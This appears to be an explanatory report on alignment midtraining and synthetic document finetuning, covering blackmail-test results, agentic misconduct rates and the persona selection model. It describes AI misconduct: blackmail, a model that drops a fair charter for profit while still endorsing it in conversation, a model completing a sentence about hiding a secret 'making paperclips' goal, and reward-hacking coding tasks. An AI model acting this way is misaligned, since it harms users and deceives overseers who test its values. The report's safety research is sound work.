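Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the company's tests for blackmail and similar conduct. The company changed its example conversations and reinforcement learning at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the documents contributed. Although the techniques were designed to change the pretraining prior, none of the published experiments needed a new pretraining run.

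### Model Spec Midtraining

Training on documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Model Spec Midtraining. The model is first trained on synthetic documents that explain the values it should have and the reasons for them, then on conversations that demonstrate some of the resulting behavior. The documents are intended to determine how the model generalizes from the conversations.

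In one demonstration, one copy of a model was trained on documents connecting a preference for cream cheese with affordability, and another copy on documents connecting it with being pro-American. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant favored cream cheese. If the method works, these conversations should push the first copy towards affordable products in general and the second towards American ones.

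Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this on six models. They pointed out that the documents might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever the later conversations contained. To isolate the combined effect, they measured a trait T, such as favoring America, in four versions of each model and calculated

[T(documents and conversations) − T(conversations only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

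The first bracket is the documents' effect when the cream cheese conversations follow, and the second is their effect without those conversations. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations. Of the 12 results, across six models and two traits, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been due to chance.

The method did much better in a test of harmful conduct by agents. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released and got these rates of misconduct:

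| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 67% | 51% |
| With examples of good conduct | 48% | 14% |
| With documents, then the same examples | 3% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference to the older model but little to the newer one, where the examples had already removed most of the misconduct. A developer would need to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

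Baines and colleagues also found that a small amount of contrary data could undo much of the benefit. When they retrained the older model with 2% of the examples reversed, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% they measured without the documents. When they reversed 20% of the examples, misconduct rose to 67% even with the documents.

They saw an even sharper reversal in an invented task in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit reduced that rate to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed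 the charter about as often as before, so a safety team that only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

The task is artificial, and Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once. They also expect large developers to have better methods than the public ones the study copied. If the sensitivity is real, safety staff who add documents after pretraining no longer need the pretraining team to change its data, but they still depend on the people who supply later training data, many of whom probably work on capabilities, to avoid contradicting the documents. For example, a coding task that rewards cheating could be the contrary 2%.

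Midtraining can also damage a model. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt by the company's interpretability team to adapt Model Spec Midtraining to Gemini 3 Flash. The team spent many weeks of staff time without success, and the documents often made the model much less capable. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one seemed to help, as did editing the documents more strictly. In the end, midtraining improved results on most of the safety tests, while example conversations improved results on all of them.

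The same project shows that safety researchers at Google DeepMind can get a pretrained checkpoint of a commercial model and the ordinary data used in its post-training. That is more access than outsiders have, and it is enough for this kind of research.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why stories about imaginary AIs would change how a real one behaves. In this account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. The Assistant's behavior therefore depends partly on the characters in the pretraining data.

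Marks and colleagues support the use of documents by citing an earlier experiment in which a description was enough to change a character's behavior. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

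Models can also imitate fictional characters when nobody wants them to. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a goal that often appears in discussions of AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that post-training would have encouraged that goal, so the model had probably learned it from text about dangerous AI.

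The persona selection model implies that developers should add examples of admirable AI characters to the base model's training data, especially characters with qualities that are rare in existing fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown or cooperating with many copies of oneself. Marks and colleagues would accept either mixing such stories into the pretraining data or using them in a separate midtraining phase. Their theory is therefore a reason to care about the base model's training data, but it doesn't require changing the main pretraining run.

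They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the theory explains. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, models may become less like characters as post-training grows longer and more intensive, and post-training grew substantially during 2025. If that happens, adding good characters may achieve less, whichever stage a developer adds them at.

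### Whether Claude is "alignment pretrained"

After Anthropic published its results, a LessWrong post announced that Claude was now "alignment pretrained". A reader objected that nothing Anthropic described had happened during pretraining. Another commenter agreed that "alignment midtrained" might be more accurate, but argued that the boundary is loose. They said both stages use the same training algorithm and differ in how much text the developer uses and how strongly each training step changes the model.

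Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Tice and colleagues generally call all unstructured text before post-training "pretraining data", so under their definition midtraining is a form of alignment pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents as midtraining and as "mechanically equivalent" to synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic has trained on such documents "in a separate mid-training phase", while Kutasov and colleagues call their method SDF.

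SDF is the more precise name for what Anthropic has described, because the researchers started from existing base models. Anthropic's collection of 300 million tokens was also small for midtraining, for which Olmo 3 used 100 billion.

Taken literally, the term "alignment pretrained" implies that Claude's pretraining team accepted a safety method. The published experiments don't support that, but they don't rule it out either, since Anthropic discloses little about its pretraining data. Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, so web pages about it will probably reach later pretraining runs even if nobody selects them for safety.

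### Four explanations for the choice of stage

Safety researchers may choose to intervene after pretraining because they have authority at that stage. SDF fits this explanation well, since it needs only a copy of the base model. But groups that control every stage of their own training have also moved towards later insertion. Tice and colleagues pretrained their own models and still recommended late insertion as a way for developers to improve an existing model without retraining it. Geodesic Research's move towards midtraining is weaker evidence against this explanation, because it may partly reflect what large developers' teams will accept.

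Cost better explains the experiments, since a researcher can test dozens of document collections on one base model. It doesn't explain why a finished collection would be kept out of the main pretraining run. Adding 300 million tokens to a run of 30 trillion would lengthen it by 0.001%, and the company is paying for the run anyway. Even a collection that made up 1% of the data would add only about 1% to the computing bill. The company might still leave the documents out because it fears harming the model or doubts that a small collection would have any effect among so much other text.

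Existing base models also have a scientific advantage. Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail test, so their pretraining data couldn't have described the test. A new model might recognize the test and behave well for that reason. When a company finds a fault in a model it has already pretrained, further training is the only way to fix the model itself without starting again.

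There is little evidence for the fourth possibility, that late insertion gives better results. Tice and colleagues found that late insertion captured most of the benefit of using the documents throughout, which makes it efficient but not superior. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, early insertion did clearly better on moral dilemmas.

Sam and colleagues also found that introducing safety data earlier in pretraining did not make their models less capable. Average scores on seven ability tests were 37.2% with safety data from the start, 36.7% when it began after a fifth of training, and 35.6% when it began after three-fifths. The models were too small to establish what would happen in a commercial model, but safety staff could cite the scores if a pretraining team objects that early safety data must reduce capability.

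Cost and the convenience of existing base models are enough to explain the experiments published so far. Authority might explain more about what companies do with the results, which is harder to observe. These explanations would predict different decisions if a developer compared early and late insertion in a fairly large model, put both versions through its full reinforcement learning, and found that early insertion made the model clearly safer with no loss of capability. Their predictions would also differ if pretraining runs became much cheaper.

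| Explanation | If early insertion won a large trial | If pretraining runs became much cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Documents stay out of the main run unless the team that controls it agrees | Little change |
| Cost of experiments | Documents enter the next main run | More safety experiments in pretraining |
| Existing base models | Documents enter the next main run, but repairs to current models stay late | Little change for repairs |
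| Better results from late insertion | This explanation would be wrong | No change |

Comparing companies would be another test, if they disclosed which team controls midtraining. If authority determines when safety documents are added, a company where the post-training team controls midtraining should add them at that stage more readily than one where the pretraining team does, even when both have the same evidence and similar costs. Both companies should add them at the same point if the decision is technical.
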